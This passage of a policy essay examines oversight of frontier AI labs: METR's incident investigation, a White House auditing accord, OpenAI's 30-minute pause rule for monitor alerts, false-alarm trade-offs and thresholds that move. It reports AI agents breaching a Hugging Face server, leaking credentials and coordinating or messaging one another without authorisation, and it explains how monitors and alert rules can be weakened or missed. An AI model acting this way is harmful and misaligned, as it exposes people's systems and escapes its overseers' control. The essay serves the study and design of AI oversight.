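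They also wrote that they knew while editing that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing a fee therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest, because METR could still lose access, a risk a little like that of Gujarat's old auditors, who could lose a customer.

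A right to investigate would further reduce managers' control over information. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a plane crash, and the airline cannot edit the board's conclusions. One of the online critics wanted AI investigators to have similar access. METR has asked to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder. It accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Such an investigation would also need staff who feel free to talk. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but the company has since dismissed its main technical contact for METR, for disputed reasons.

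### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Companies should control the risks from their models, have an internal team check those controls, and have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the problems get fixed.

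The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

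As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check. The committees could first meet on the day the standards are due, before an auditor has reported anything. Even those meetings are only an aim, according to the White House's words quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

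The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

An AI auditor could report its findings to a company's independent directors. If those directors also hired the auditor, set the fee and decided what to examine, executives would lose much of their influence over the audit. Similarly, US law has since 2002 required listed companies to have independent directors hire and oversee the accountants who audit their finances. But those accountants work to detailed standards, and AI auditors don't yet have comparable ones.

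The table compares the accord with the other forms of independent review.

| | Who appoints the reviewers | Who pays | What they may see | Who receives the findings | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes | A board committee | The company, from a budget the committee approves | Any record or employee | The committee | Managers |
| NASA's engineers, as the *Columbia* investigators proposed | Headquarters | Headquarters | The programme's technical work | NASA's leaders | The engineers, who can refuse waivers |
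| Gujarat's new audits | The regulator, at random | A common pool | Air and water pollution | The regulator | Plants, or the regulator punishes them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Records that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI, then the public | Nobody |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | What the company and its auditor agree | A board committee | The committee, by a voluntary promise |

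The government would still depend on the companies to tell it what their auditors found. A sponsor that wanted to see the findings itself could require the auditor's full report as a condition of a contract.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Even good reviewers usually arrive too late to stop something that unfolds in hours. In August, OpenAI announced new rules for decisions like the one its on-call staff made on 27 June, when they let a test continue despite an alert. The rules work roughly like this:

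1. Software monitors a model's activity while it trains or takes a test. Automated investigators then take a closer look at anything suspicious, including the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
2. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes.
3. For the most severe alerts, such as a suspected breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research teams at any hour.
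4. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Before both shuttle accidents, the people who were worried had to show there was a danger. OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, so a responder who says "I don't know what this is" has given enough reason to stop.

The deadline may still be too long. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the agents first got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal information at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, working passwords and other credentials were on the message board. OpenAI is building software to stop a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity without waiting for a person.

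Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure as calling for an immediate pause, but OpenAI's own word is "expected". A responder afraid of interrupting an expensive training run may look hard for a reason to call an alert false. The company is also still deciding which behaviours belong at each severity level, so a manager might avoid the rule by rating an alert as less severe. OpenAI says it will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the executive who approves the restart is also responsible for finishing the model on time, the pause could be very short.

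OpenAI writes the rule, pays for the monitoring and employs everyone who receives the alerts. The published plan does not include automatic notice to directors, although the board's Safety and Security Committee has general oversight. The rule could therefore stop a dangerous test without the board hearing about it. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by sending the committee a complete log of severe alerts, with the time of each decision and the reason for it. An outside reviewer could re-examine a random fifth of the alerts that staff had dismissed, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

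### False alarms

A rule like this will often stop harmless work. Suppose OpenAI's monitors check 10,000 runs a week, ten of which involve a serious breach. Suppose also that they catch nine of the ten but raise severe alerts about 1% of the harmless runs. Staff would receive about 109 alerts a week, of which only nine would be real. At half an hour per alert, each team would spend about 55 hours a week on them. These numbers are invented, but monitors of rare events tend to raise many false alerts.

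If staff could identify 95 of the 100 false alerts in time, they would pause 14 runs, nine of them for good reason. If they could identify only 50, they would pause 59 runs, 50 of them unnecessarily.

Pausing every time could still be right. If a pause costs $200,000 and a missed breach costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.4%. Even in the worse case, the chance is nine in 59, or about 15%. But the people whose work keeps stopping would see mostly wasted time and not the breaches the pauses prevented, so they would soon ask someone to relax the rule.

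Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously. In the online discussion of METR's investigation, one commenter worried that people responsible for alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents would see hacking attempts too often to investigate them. Another replied that anyone who read the records of the Hugging Face attack would have recognised it as extremely bad. That may be true of an attack that dramatic, but on 27 June responders saw part of a less dramatic one and were not alarmed.

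The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs. Managers might want to cut it to save computing power when a competitor is close to releasing a better model, so the board should have to approve any reduction.

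### Thresholds that move

Some trigger rules apply to a whole model instead of a single run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, is supposed to require stronger safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold. In August, OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The company had recently paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might meet the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, The Next Web reported.

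OpenAI may well be right that the framework is out of date, since a rule written for chatbots in 2023 is unlikely to fit agents that cooperate with one another. But when a company rewrites a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the old threshold was wrong or merely inconvenient. The company's own staff may also find it hard to tell. Shuttle officials, for example, seem to have believed their own claim that a partly eroded O-ring had a safety factor of three.

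A few precautions would make honest changes easier to recognise. OpenAI could judge Astra by the old threshold and apply the new one only to later models. If it could not wait, it could publish Astra's result under both thresholds. Independent directors could approve the change after hearing from someone who opposed it. A company could still weaken its rules, but it would have to do so openly.

### Signals no rule foresaw

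OpenAI's new list of behaviours that staff must escalate will include unauthorised coordination between agents, because the company's agents have already done this. Rules tend to cover the kind of accident that has already happened, and may miss a different kind.

Tests of a new rule can hide this weakness. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. But it says that when it reviewed past training, it used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour. If the monitors detected the attack now, that would be only weak evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar one.

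Evaluators face a similar problem, because a rule that requires a rerun when ten attempts raise the score works only if someone has already thought about the number of attempts. The next flaw might be in the wording of the questions, or the model might have lacked a tool it needed. Independent reviewers can find such flaws because they are free to look for problems nobody has listed, and the company can then turn their findings into rules.

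A company can also require staff to report surprising model behavior. For example, staff who see a model do something they can't explain within a day would have to report it to the internal auditors, who would ask other teams whether they had seen anything like it. Most of these reports would probably turn out to describe ordinary software faults. But under this rule, the OpenAI team that saw agents leaving messages for one another would have had to report it in late May, without first deciding whether it was dangerous.
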